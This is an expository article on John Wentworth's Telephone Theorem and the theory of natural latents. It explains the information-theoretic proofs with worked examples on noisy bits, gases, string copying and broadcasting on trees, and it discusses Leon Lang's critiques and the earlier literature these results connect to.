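# Natural latents and the Telephone Theorem: how high-level structure survives in low-level systems

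## High-level variables and the measures of information

The Telephone Theorem and the theory of natural latents are mathematical accounts of high-level variables, which are quantities, such as temperature, that summarise a system of many small parts and leave out most of the detail. Both use information theory to explain why a few such quantities are often enough for prediction, and when two observers must end up with the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), developed both, working with David Lorell on natural latents.

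A one-litre box of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full classical description lists six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. Nobody could write that list down, and it would soon be useless for prediction anyway, because collisions amplify even the smallest error. A few totals are much more useful. In *The Telephone Theorem*, the 2021 post that set out the first result, Wentworth picks energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box as the quantities that matter for long-term prediction.

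The choice of high-level variables is partly up to the observer. An observer can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or, for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, use temperature in place of energy, since each determines the other. These changes only relabel the information. An observer can also track whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd at noon, but that doesn't help predict the gas a minute later. However, anyone who wants to predict the gas far ahead has to keep the energy, or something that determines it. The problem is to find which variables every good predictor of a given system must include in some form, and which are the observer's choice.

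Wentworth's motive for asking is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural", meaning that they correspond to physical subsystems for which a few numbers can summarize everything relevant far away. His progress report of September 2021, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims: that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds whatever matters at a distance; that these summaries are the ones people think and talk with; and that a wide variety of learners, built in different ways, arrive at roughly the same ones. These claims are about the world and about learners, so proofs alone cannot settle them. The theorems are narrower. Given a probability distribution, they establish which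 summaries exist and who must share them.

The work began in earnest in April 2021. Wentworth hoped to compute the summaries in simulations by treating chaotic systems as roughly linear within small regions. The plan failed almost immediately, because chaos comes from trajectories that leave a region and loop back, which can't be seen within any small region. Around the same time, he proved that only quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system can preserve information perfectly, but he set the result aside as useless for noisy systems. Two and a half months later, he realized that information about a source can't increase from one surrounding layer to the next, so it must level off, and that his earlier result described the levelled-off state. This became the Telephone Theorem, which was his main foundation for about a year and a half, as he wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023).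 Real systems satisfy exact conditions only approximately, and in *The Plan*, his update for 2024, Wentworth calls the poor handling of approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics. At the end of 2023, he and Lorell introduced natural latents, which addressed this problem. These are, roughly, variables that can be determined from either of two parts of a system and that account for all the dependence between those parts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025) gives the theory in its most developed form.

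### Equal predictions, different internals

Two models can make all the same predictions and still have different parts. Wentworth and Lorell credit Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) with making this problem famous. For example, imagine two screens that each display a bit, where the two bits always match and 0 and 1 come up equally often. In one model, a hidden coin toss sets both screens. In another, there is no hidden coin, and the first screen's bit is random and the second screen copies it. A third model has two hidden coins, one that sets both screens and one that does nothing. No amount of data from the screens can distinguish these three models.

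Quine's own thesis was stronger. As Johannesson (2022) formulates it in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, every scientific theory has a rival that matches it on all observable matters but contradicts it, and the rival must be more than the same theory in other words. This last condition is needed because swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook would produce a text that contradicts the original, but nobody would count it as a new theory. Quine left open whether his thesis was true. Johannesson proves it, under several readings of its terms, for all consistent theories that postulate infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. Wentworth and Lorell need a much weaker claim, because their problem arises as soon as two equally good models can differ internally, and the screens already show that they can.

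Two models can make the same predictions without sharing internal variables, which is a practical difficulty for anyone looking for human concepts inside a neural network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a 2024 post, gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice models a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and her model contains a variable for the bias. Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network, and their predictions agree. This agreement does not guarantee that any part of Bob's network corresponds to Alice's variable. Similarly, a network that writes text much as people do might organise the world in ways no person would recognise.

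The post distinguishes two kinds of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Researchers can try to reduce a network to a simpler equivalent circuit, which is conceptually easier, or they can try to match something inside the network to something outside it that people also have a concept of. The post places most of the value for alignment in the second kind. People have cared about friends and trees since long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields that make them up. A machine that is to act on what people care about needs the concepts people use to think about those things.

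In practice, concepts seem to match more often than Quine's problem suggests. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down its possible meanings, and that researchers find much in neural networks that looks like human concepts. These observations are suggestive, but Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove a guarantee. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, identifiability, which is the question of when training recovers the variables that really generated the data. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that one training method, LeJEPA, recovers them up to a linear transformation in a broad class of worlds, provided that the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. That result depends on a particular method and on assumptions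 about the true generating variables. Wentworth and Lorell instead compare two models that already agree on the observables, and ask what both must have in common.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

A *random variable* is a quantity with a probability for each value it might take. For example, the result X of a fair coin toss is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. *Observables* are the variables that make up the data, or the parts into which someone has divided the low-level system. A *latent* is an unobserved variable added to a model to explain the observables. The tosses of a bent coin are observables, and the coin's bias (the probability that it lands heads) is a latent.

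The *entropy* of X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

The sum is over the possible values x. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose a noisy line transmits a fair bit X and flips it one time in ten, and let Y be the bit that arrives. Someone who sees Y can guess X correctly nine times in ten, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, the same as for the bent coin. If H(X|Y) is zero, Y determines X, so X is a function of Y. If it is small, X is nearly a function of Y, and Wentworth and Lorell use the number of bits to measure how far X is from being one.

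*Mutual information* is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the noisy line this comes to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The measure is symmetric, so Y reduces the uncertainty about X by as much as X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares two probability distributions over the same values, typically the true one P and a model's version Q:

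D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It measures the average number of extra bits per observation needed to compress data drawn from P with a code built for Q. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a code built for a fair coin uses 0.53 extra bits per toss. Using a code built for the nine-in-ten coin on a fair one takes 0.74 extra bits per toss, so the order of P and Q matters. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is a special case. It is the divergence of the true joint distribution of X and Y from the distribution they would have if they were independent.

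### Which variables depend on which

Two variables X1 and X2 are *conditionally independent* given a third, Λ, when

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ)

for every value of the three. Once one knows Λ, that is, X1 is no further help in predicting X2. Tosses of the bent coin behave this way. To someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely, a first head raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, because it is evidence about the bias. To someone who knows that the bias is 0.9, the probability is 0.9 whatever the first toss showed. Knowing a third variable can also have the opposite effect. Two separate fair coins are independent, but tell someone whether they match, and either coin then reveals the other.

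In a *Markov chain*, written X → Y → Z, all influence from X to Z passes through Y, so X and Z are independent given Y. For example, a bit sent through two noisy lines in sequence forms a Markov chain, where X is its value at the start, Y is its value between the lines, and Z is its value at the end.

A *Bayes net* extends the idea to any number of variables. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents and never form a loop. The joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the bent coin, the diagram has arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2, and the product is P(λ) P(x1|λ) P(x2|λ). The only restriction comes from the missing arrow between X1 and X2, which means they are independent given Λ. An arrow allows dependence but does not require it, so three unrelated coins also satisfy this diagram.

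Wentworth and Lorell measure how well a given distribution fits a diagram by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the product that the diagram prescribes. If the divergence is at most ε bits, the distribution satisfies the diagram to within ε. For example, a diagram with no arrow between the two ends of the noisy line has an error of 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the ends. Because these errors are measured in bits, one can add them up through a proof, so the theory also applies to systems that only nearly meet its conditions.

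A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that cuts a diagram in two, so that everything on one side is independent of everything on the other given the blanket. When a bit passes down four noisy lines in a row, the middle copy is a blanket between the two earlier copies and the two later ones. Wentworth's physical example in *The Telephone Theorem* is a box that someone closes and later opens. The contents can interact with the rest of the world only through the walls or through the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening. Together, these form the blanket.

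### The data-processing inequality

If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The *data-processing inequality* says that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. This holds whether the step from Y to Z adds noise, copies Y or performs any computation on it.

The proof takes two lines. One can count the information that Y and Z jointly hold about X in either order, starting with Y and adding what Z contributes, or starting with Z and adding what Y contributes:

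I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the mutual information that remains between X and Z once we know Y. It is zero in a Markov chain X → Y → Z, so I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The last term also equals the amount of information lost. In the example of the bit sent down two noisy lines, each line flips the bit 10% of the time, so Y has 0.53 bits of information about X. Z differs from X 18% of the time, so it has only 0.32 bits. The second line has therefore lost 0.21 bits, which no later processing can recover.

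A step need not lose any information. If the second line always flips every bit, anyone who knows this can recover Y from Z. A computation can also make information easier to use, as when a program decrypts a file with a key it already has, but it does not add information about X. The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when I(X;Y|Z) is zero, which means that someone who knows Z would learn nothing more about X from Y.

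## What the Telephone Theorem says and how it is proved

In the children's game of Telephone, each player in a line whispers to the next what they heard. By the end of a long line the words are usually wrong, but the last player may still be able to guess the original message's length, which players pass on fairly reliably. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth treats physical systems as very long lines of this kind. He argues that over enough steps, information disappears unless each step preserves it almost perfectly. The surviving information must be carried by quantities that keep the same value from one step to the next.

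### A chain of messages

Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2, ... the versions that follow. The theorem assumes that they form a Markov chain, M0 → M1 → M2 → ..., so that each message depends on the past only through the one before it:

P(m0, m1, ..., mn) = P(m0) P(m1|m0) ... P(mn|mn−1)

The game satisfies this condition if each player hears only their neighbour. A player who overheard an earlier whisper would violate it. A message can be any size, as long as it includes everything through which the past can affect the future. In physical examples, a single message may be the state of trillions of molecules.

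Nested Markov blankets turn a physical system into such a chain. Wentworth's example is measuring a hot toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. A closed shell of air surrounds the toaster, a larger shell surrounds that one, and so on out to the thermometer. Physical influences are local, so the toaster can affect the outer air only through the shells in between. M0 is the toaster's temperature, and Mn is the state of the nth shell throughout the period of interest. (The state at one instant would miss heat that had already passed.) Each shell then separates everything inside it from everything outside.

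The outer shells are cooler, but a predictable drop in temperature loses no information, just as a line that always flips the bit loses none. Random air currents do lose information, because nobody can correct for them. Starlight also crosses many layers, in its case of nearly empty space, and it gets through because each layer passes it on almost unchanged.

### Why the losses must die away

The data-processing inequality implies that I(M0;Mn+1) is never larger than I(M0;Mn). Mutual information is also never negative. A sequence that never increases and is bounded below converges, so I(M0;Mn) approaches a limit as n grows, provided that it was finite to begin with.

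The total loss is therefore finite too. If M1 holds 10 bits about M0, then at most 100 steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more, and at most 1,000 can lose a hundredth of a bit or more. For any threshold, however small, every step beyond some point loses less than that.

The limit may be zero, in which case the chain eventually loses all information about M0. If the limit is above zero, some information about M0 remains after any number of steps, and the rest of the proof identifies what carries it.

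### When a step loses nothing

Leon Lang, who later co-wrote a critical review of Wentworth's programme, worked out the details for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. It is enough to consider three variables, M0 → M1 → M2, because M0 and any two successive messages also form a Markov chain. Lang's lemma is that M1 and M2 carry equal information about M0 exactly when

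P(M0|m1) = P(M0|m2) for every pair m1, m2 that can occur together

Here P(M0|m1) is the *posterior*, the probability that someone who has seen the message m1 should assign to each possible original. The lemma requires two people who see successive messages to reach the same conclusions about M0, whichever messages they see.

The proof starts with the information lost between M1 and M2, which is I(M0;M1|M2). If this is zero, M1 adds no information about M0 once M2 is known, so P(M0|m1, m2) = P(M0|m2). In the original chain, M2 also adds no information about M0 once M1 is known, so P(M0|m1, m2) = P(M0|m1). The two posteriors are therefore equal.

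Conversely, suppose the posteriors agree for every pair that can occur. The chain again gives P(M0|m1, m2) = P(M0|m1), and by assumption this equals P(M0|m2). So M0 and M1 are independent given M2, which means I(M0;M1|M2) is zero and the step loses no information.

### From equal posteriors to a deterministic constraint

Let f1 be the function that takes each value of M1 to the posterior distribution over M0 it produces, and define f2 in the same way for M2. The lemma then becomes f1(M1) = f2(M2) with probability 1, which is the deterministic constraint in the theorem.

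Lang's version of the theorem is as follows. For any n ≥ 1, Mn and Mn+1 carry equal information about M0 if and only if there are functions fn and fn+1 such that

fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1, and

P(M0 | Mn = mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn) = fn(mn)), and likewise for n+1

By the lemma, the posteriors satisfy the upper line. The lower line requires that someone who keeps only the value of fn can still infer as much about M0 as from the whole message. Suppose that several messages lead to the same posterior p. Someone who knows only that the message was one of these has to average their posteriors, and the average of several copies of p is p. So the posterior satisfies the lower line as well.

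The other direction takes one line. If suitable functions exist, then for any m1 and m2 that can occur together,

P(M0|m1) = P(M0|f1(m1)) = P(M0|f2(m2)) = P(M0|m2)

and by the lemma the step loses nothing.

Without the requirement on M0, the equation fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) would be trivial to satisfy. A function that assigns the number 7 to every message satisfies it in any system. But the 7 contains no information about M0, so this function meets the requirement only when the messages themselves contain no information about M0.

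Other functions can replace the posterior. If only the length of a whispered message survives, the length itself works, and so does any one-to-one relabelling of it. The posterior is still the smallest choice, because any function that meets the requirement on M0 also determines the posterior. Statisticians call such a summary a *minimal sufficient statistic*, and *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) proves that the posterior is one for any two variables with finitely many values. Since a posterior always exists, the theorem does not by itself supply a familiar quantity such as length or temperature, which is part of why Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological".

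The argument also has a gap. The convergence argument shows that losses shrink towards zero, but Lang's theorem covers only a step that loses exactly nothing. A chain can lose a little information at every step forever, in which case no step meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Wentworth's formal statement in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* is about the limit as n grows, but Lang pointed out that the original post proved only the exact case. Lang has since marked his write-up as obsolete in favour of *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review he wrote with two colleagues, one of whom contributed a formal proof of the theorem.

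### What information theorists already knew

When a step loses no information about M0, the variables form a Markov chain in two orders, M0 → M1 → M2 and M0 → M2 → M1. Information theorists had studied this situation before Wentworth. Banerjee and Griffith call the result the "double markovity" lemma. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) gives it in almost the same form as Lang's theorem: both chains hold if and only if some function of M1 equals some function of M2 with probability 1 and M0 is independent of both messages given that common value. The paper credits the lemma to Problem 16.25 in the second edition of Csiszár and Körner's textbook *Information Theory* (2011).

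The central step of the Telephone Theorem was therefore a textbook exercise ten years before Wentworth's post, and the convergence argument follows directly from the data-processing inequality. Wentworth's contribution was to apply these facts to nested blankets in any physical system, and to propose that most human concepts summarise the surviving quantities.

The proof in Banerjee and Griffith, unlike Lang's, also shows what information in either message is enough to work out the posterior over M0. Suppose the possible values of M1 are listed in one column and those of M2 in another, with a line between any two values that can occur together. The diagram falls into one or more connected pieces. By the lemma, the posterior over M0 is the same at both ends of every line, so it is the same throughout each piece. The information needed is therefore which piece the pair (M1, M2) belongs to,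 and either message is enough to determine that.

The pieces depend only on M1 and M2, so one can find them without deciding what M0 is. Their entropy, which is the uncertainty about which piece will come up, is the *Gács–Körner common information* of the two messages. Claude Shannon described the same idea in a little-known note about two decades before Péter Gács and János Körner introduced it. The common information is also the largest number of bits that the two messages can both hold about any source without loss between them. If every value of M1 can occur with every value of M2, there is only one piece, and the common information is zero. Very little noise is enough to cause this. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a case in which any noise reduces the common information from one bit to zero.

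### A flipped bit and a copied bit

Suppose M0 consists of two independent fair bits. At each step, the first bit flips with probability 0.1, and the second stays the same.

Let q be the probability that the noisy bit differs from its original value after n steps. It will differ after one more step if it differs now and does not flip, or if it matches now and flips, so the new probability is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). Since q starts at 0, it equals (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2 after n steps, which approaches one half as n grows.

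| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is wrong | Bits kept by the noisy bit | Bits kept by the copied bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 33.6% | 0.08 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.008 | 1 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 49.4% | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |

The total falls towards one bit, which is what the copied bit carries. The lemma shows why the noisy bit keeps losing information. The noisy bit can be 1 in M1 and 0 in M2. Someone who sees only M1 then assigns a 90% probability to the original being 1, while someone who sees only M2 assigns 18%. Because these two messages can occur together but lead to different posteriors, the step from M1 to M2 must lose information.

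In the diagram of possible pairs, all messages in which the copied bit is 0 form one piece, and all those in which it is 1 form another. The common information of any two successive messages is therefore exactly one bit. But every step in this chain loses some information, because the noisy bit always still carries a little information about its starting value. After ten steps, someone who sees the noisy bit as 1 still assigns a 55% probability to its having started as 1. The posterior depends on the copied bit alone only in the limit.

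The quantity that survives can be one that is recoverable only from several parts of the message together. Suppose instead that each step replaces the two bits with a random pair of the same parity, so that 01 becomes 01 or 10 with equal probability, and 00 becomes 00 or 11. After one step, neither bit alone contains any information about the original pair, but you can still tell from the two together whether the original pair matched, which is one bit of information. No more information is lost after the first step, so Lang's theorem applies exactly, with parity as the function f.

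### A gas followed over time

Wentworth also applies the theorem to a closed box of gas, using time in place of distance. Each message is a complete snapshot of the box, with the position and velocity of every molecule. If the box exchanges nothing with its surroundings, the past can affect the future only through the present state, so successive snapshots form a Markov chain.

Collisions quickly destroy most of the detail. When two molecules collide in ordinary air, a small error in the direction of approach grows by a factor of about a hundred or more in the direction in which they part, and the next collision multiplies it again. After a few dozen collisions, which take a few billionths of a second, even a minute uncertainty makes the molecule's path unpredictable. Wentworth relies on quantum mechanics for an initial uncertainty that no measurement can remove. Information about where each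 molecule started therefore disappears from later snapshots, as it does for the noisy bit.

A collision also moves energy from one molecule to another but leaves the total unchanged. The number of molecules stays the same because none can leave, and rigid walls keep the volume fixed. Each of these facts is a deterministic constraint between one snapshot and the next. The total energy resembles the parity of the two bits because it depends on all the molecules and can't be determined from any single one.

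In an ideal gas, temperature and density already determine the pressure, and the three together don't determine the size of the box. Wentworth's claim that temperature, density and pressure would serve equally well for long-term prediction is therefore not quite right for such a gas.

The theorem as proved concerns what can be inferred about the first snapshot from a late one, but it also limits how well the first can predict the late one. If M0 depends on Mn only through fn(Mn), then knowing M0 helps to predict Mn only by helping to predict fn(Mn). For the gas, fn(Mn) includes the energy, which an observer can calculate from the first snapshot. The box's energy, number of molecules and volume are the same an hour later, and an observer who knows them can ignore everything else in the first snapshot when predicting the second.

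The claim that energy, molecule number and volume are the gas's only constraints comes from physics, not from the theorem, and it depends on the container. In a perfectly smooth spherical container, the walls can push molecules only towards the centre, so the gas's total angular momentum also stays constant. In a mixture of gases that do not react, the number of molecules of each kind stays constant. Wentworth allows for such cases and would add any further constraints to the list. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the 2023 review, uses the Telephone Theorem as a case study in separating what a theorem implies from how people interpret it. The distinction matters for the gas because the theorem guarantees that only constraints can carry information for ever, but does not identify those constraints.

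The noise is also essential to the example. In classical mechanics without noise, an exact snapshot determines every later and earlier snapshot, however chaotic the motion. No step would lose information, and the preserved quantity would be the complete state of every molecule. Rounding the positions and velocities would introduce losses, but the rounded snapshots might no longer form a Markov chain, because an earlier one could contain details that rounding removed from the latest one.

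## How far the Telephone Theorem reaches when there is noise and copying

The exact form of the Telephone Theorem covers steps that lose no information, but almost every physical step adds some noise. In his original post, Wentworth pointed out that a constraint needs to hold only in the limit, so its two sides can differ at every step as long as the difference shrinks towards zero. He expected this to matter in practice mainly when a system makes many copies of the same information.

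### Copying a length

In his example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They repeat this with each new piece, so layer n contains 2ⁿ strings. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s.

The layers form a Markov chain, and the average length in a layer contains everything that the layer can reveal about the original. The two errors in the first layer partly cancel, so its average has an error variance of s²/2. The second layer adds four new errors, whose average has a variance of s²/4, and the third adds s²/8. The average of layer n therefore estimates the original length with variance

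s²/2 + s²/4 + ... + s²/2ⁿ = s²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This never exceeds s². The last layer gives a slightly better estimate than a single string cut directly from the original, no matter how many rounds of copying there are.

Without the doubling, each string has only one successor, and the variance of the accumulated error after n steps is ns², which grows without limit. The table compares the two cases when s is 1 mm and the original length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mm.

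| Steps | Typical error, one copy per string | Bits kept | Typical error, two copies per string | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 3.33 | 0.71 mm | 3.83 |
| 5 | 2.2 mm | 2.20 | 0.98 mm | 3.35 |
| 10 | 3.2 mm | 1.73 | 1.00 mm | 3.33 |
| 100 | 10 mm | 0.50 | 1.00 mm | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 32 mm | 0.07 | 1.00 mm | 3.33 |

The constraint that carries the surviving information is that successive layers have the same average. The averages of layers n and n + 1 differ by an error with variance s²/2ⁿ⁺¹, so they get closer as n grows, but the probability that they are exactly equal is zero for every n. Lang and his co-authors warn about this in *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*. Readers who learn that the constraint holds "with probability 1 in the limit" naturally suppose, wrongly in this case, that exact equality becomes more likely as n grows.

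A constraint that appears only in the limit need not involve averaging of this kind, though Wentworth suspected that it always does. Suppose a single bit passes through a series of lines that flip it with probability 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on. Every line is noisy and nothing is averaged, but about half a bit of information survives for ever.

It also matters how quickly the noise shrinks. If the nth line instead flips the bit with probability 0.1/n, the flip probabilities are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. These approach zero, but their sum is infinite, so the information eventually disappears, although about 0.002 bits remain after a million steps. Wentworth remarks that it is enough for the approximation to improve at each step and converge, but this condition is too weak.

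### Copying a bit down a tree

In the string example, information survives however large s is, but with bits it may not survive if there is too much noise. Let each bit have two copies, each of which flips independently with probability p, let each copy have two copies of its own, and so on. Mathematicians call this *broadcasting on trees*. *Reconstruction for the Asymmetric Ising Model on Regular Trees* (2017) describes the *reconstruction problem* as whether the nth generation still holds a non-vanishing amount of information about the root, the original bit, as n grows.

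Doubling helps here too, because averaging 2ⁿ bits reduces the noise by a factor of roughly 2^(n/2). The difficulty is that each flip also weakens the signal. A string's expected length is the same as its parent's, but a bit's expected value moves towards an even chance of 0 or 1, by a factor of 1 − 2p per step. Averaging wins if √2 × (1 − 2p) is greater than 1, or equivalently if

2(1 − 2p)² > 1

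which means that p must be below about 0.146. Relatives in the tree share some of their errors, which complicates the calculation but leaves the threshold where it is.

Harry Kesten and Bernard Stigum found this threshold in 1966 while studying how populations branch. According to *An Information-Percolation Bound for Spin Synchronization on General Graphs* (2018), William Evans, Claire Kenyon, Yuval Peres and Leonard Schulman later found the threshold for bits on trees of other shapes. Their general result uses a version of the tree in which each link is kept with probability (1 − 2p)² and otherwise deleted. Information about the root survives if this probability is above the level at which an infinite unbroken path from the root becomes possible, and disappears if it is below. In the binary tree, that level is one half.

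At p = 0.1, every path down the tree is the same as the noisy chain whose information disappeared in the earlier table. Twenty steps down, a single bit contains about 0.0001 bits of information about the root. But that layer has about a million bits, and the number of 1s among them has a correlation of 0.66 with the root. The correlation stays near that value at every later layer, so at least 0.3 bits of information about the root survive.

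When each variable can take more than two values, counting can miss some of the information that survives. The Kesten–Stigum condition then becomes dλ² > 1, where d is the number of copies and λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of copying probabilities (1 − 2p for a bit). *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) reviews what happens below this threshold. Elchanan Mossel showed in 2001 that some systems still preserve information there. He and Peres proved that the counts of each value carry no information in the limit, so the information must lie in how the values are arranged across the tree. This is stronger evidence against Wentworth's guess about averages than a line whose noise fades, because here the noise is the same at every step.

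### How fast information fades

The Telephone Theorem establishes that losses die away but not how quickly. *Strong data-processing inequalities* often fill this gap. The ordinary inequality only rules out gains, whereas a strong one sets a minimum loss. For a given noisy step from Y to Z, it supplies a number η, the *contraction coefficient*, such that

I(X;Z) ≤ η I(X;Y)

for every X that affects Z only through Y. The inequality counts as strong, in the terminology of *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021), when η is less than 1. For a line that flips a bit with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)². At p = 0.1 each line passes on at most 64% of the information it receives, so the amount at least halves every two steps. At p = 0.01 it can take 17 steps to halve.

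The same coefficient explains why information about the root of a tree disappears when p is too large. Given the root, the two halves of the tree are independent, so together they can't hold more information about it than the sum of what each holds alone. Each half connects to the root through one noisy link, which passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2p)². If In is the information that layer n holds about the root, then

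In ≤ 2(1 − 2p)² In−1

At p = 0.2, the factor is 0.72, so the million bits in layer 20 together hold at most 0.0014 bits of information. Evans and Schulman introduced this bounding method in 1993, and *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) extends it to general Bayes nets.

If a step preserves anything perfectly, η is 1 and the bound gives no rate. Lin and Tegmark's *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2017) shows when such preservation can continue forever in processes with finitely many states and the same rule at every step. If every state can eventually lead to every other and the process does not cycle, the mutual information between two times falls exponentially with the gap between them. In the long run each step multiplies it by λ², which is again 0.64 for the bit that flips 10% of the time. If either condition fails, some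 information may last. The copied bit from the earlier example lasts because it divides the states into two groups that never mix. A process that alternates strictly between 0 and 1 always preserves which value it started with.

Lin and Tegmark also measured how much one symbol reveals about another in real sequences, including English and French text, a Bach partita and 178 million base pairs of human DNA. The information falls roughly as a power of the distance between the symbols, much more slowly than exponential decay. They showed that hierarchical grammars, in which phrases contain smaller phrases, can produce this pattern.

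Information falls off with distance much more slowly in a tree than in a chain. Two symbols d places apart in a binary tree typically have a common ancestor about log₂ d levels up, so doubling the distance adds only two links to the path between them. With 10% noise on each link, going from 10 places apart to 100 reduces the information they share by a factor of about 19. In a chain with the same noise, it would fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

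Lin and Tegmark conclude that no Markov process can produce a power law, but their conclusion depends on the number of states being finite. The chain of single strings is a Markov process in which the strings can have infinitely many lengths, and its information falls roughly as 1/n.

Wentworth describes long-range information as roughly binary, either almost perfectly preserved or lost. Information that decays as a power law also approaches zero with distance, so it does not contradict the theorem. But over the length of a page or a piece of music, much of the information is only partly lost. The comparison with text is imperfect, because the theorem's messages must include every channel of influence, and a single letter does not.

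### Lang's objections

Lang summarizes the near-tautology as two claims, that the posterior is all one needs to keep and that the information eventually levels off. He still found the result interesting and the proof nontrivial.

The review he wrote with two colleagues extends the objection. The theorem puts no limit on the summary's size, though writing the posterior as fn(Mn) makes it easy to picture a short one. It applies just as well to a chain that preserves everything. Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". In his reply to the review, he agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed, based on physics, that deterministic constraints would be few, and he accepted that this was arguably not true in general.

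Wentworth also valued the result for a practical reason. In a passage that *Natural Abstractions* quotes, he argues that looking for constraints means solving equations, which is much easier than integrating over every state of a large system. The result would then be useful even if it were nearly a tautology. However, an exact search would find only trivial constraints in the string example, so the method has to allow for error from the start.

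The original post proved only the exact case, so Lang also objected that it did not show that the constraints settle into a fixed form when the information merely converges. The formal theorem in *Natural Abstractions* partly answers this by proving that the posteriors converge in probability to a limiting random variable. For large n, very little information is lost between Mn and any later message, so the two messages almost always lead to nearly the same conclusions about M0.

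The Telephone Theorem guarantees that the values of the functions fn converge, but not that the functions ever become a single formula, like the one for the energy of a gas. Suppose a series of offices passes on a file, and each office decrypts it and encrypts it again with a new key. Someone who knows all the keys can recover the same file from any office, but needs a different calculation each time. Under the theorem, the file still counts as perfectly preserved.

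Lang's remaining objection was about which end of the chain varies. The theorem fixes M0 and describes what information increasingly distant messages carry about it. Wentworth wanted to conclude that a summary of a nearby object, containing only a few facts about it, is enough to predict everything far away. Lang did not see how the mathematics justified discarding the other facts, since different distant things might depend on different ones.

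Suppose an object contains a thousand independent bits, and a thousand perfect wires each carry one of them to a different place. An observer at the end of one wire needs to know only the bit it carries, but predicting what all the observers will see requires all thousand. The theorem, applied to shells that cut every wire, correctly implies that all thousand bits survive, but it does not provide a smaller summary that would serve every observer.

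Wentworth later worked on *resampling* partly to find one object that contains the summaries for every chain. Resampling means repeatedly choosing a variable and redrawing its value at random, given the current values of the others. This soon erases information that only one variable holds, but information that many variables share can last. He argued that, for any choice of blankets, the information that survives the chain also survives resampling. *Natural Abstractions* only sketches the argument and leaves open whether it can be made into a proof.

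### Chains of finite length

The Telephone Theorem is about infinite distance, but real chains are finite, and a neural network may have fewer than a hundred layers. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the problem with a rotating gear. The gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. The theorem would therefore discard the speed, which is a useful high-level variable because people stand near gears. Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism.

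Error correction can preserve information for a very long time, though not for ever. Suppose a machine stores 101 copies of a bit. At each step, every copy flips with probability 0.1, and the machine then resets all of them to the majority value. All the copies could flip at once, so by Lin and Tegmark's result the information eventually falls to zero. But the majority is wrong only about once in 10²⁴ steps. At one step per second, the bit would typically last about two million times the age of the universe. The information also falls to zero in the limit for a single noisy line that scrambles the bit within a minute.

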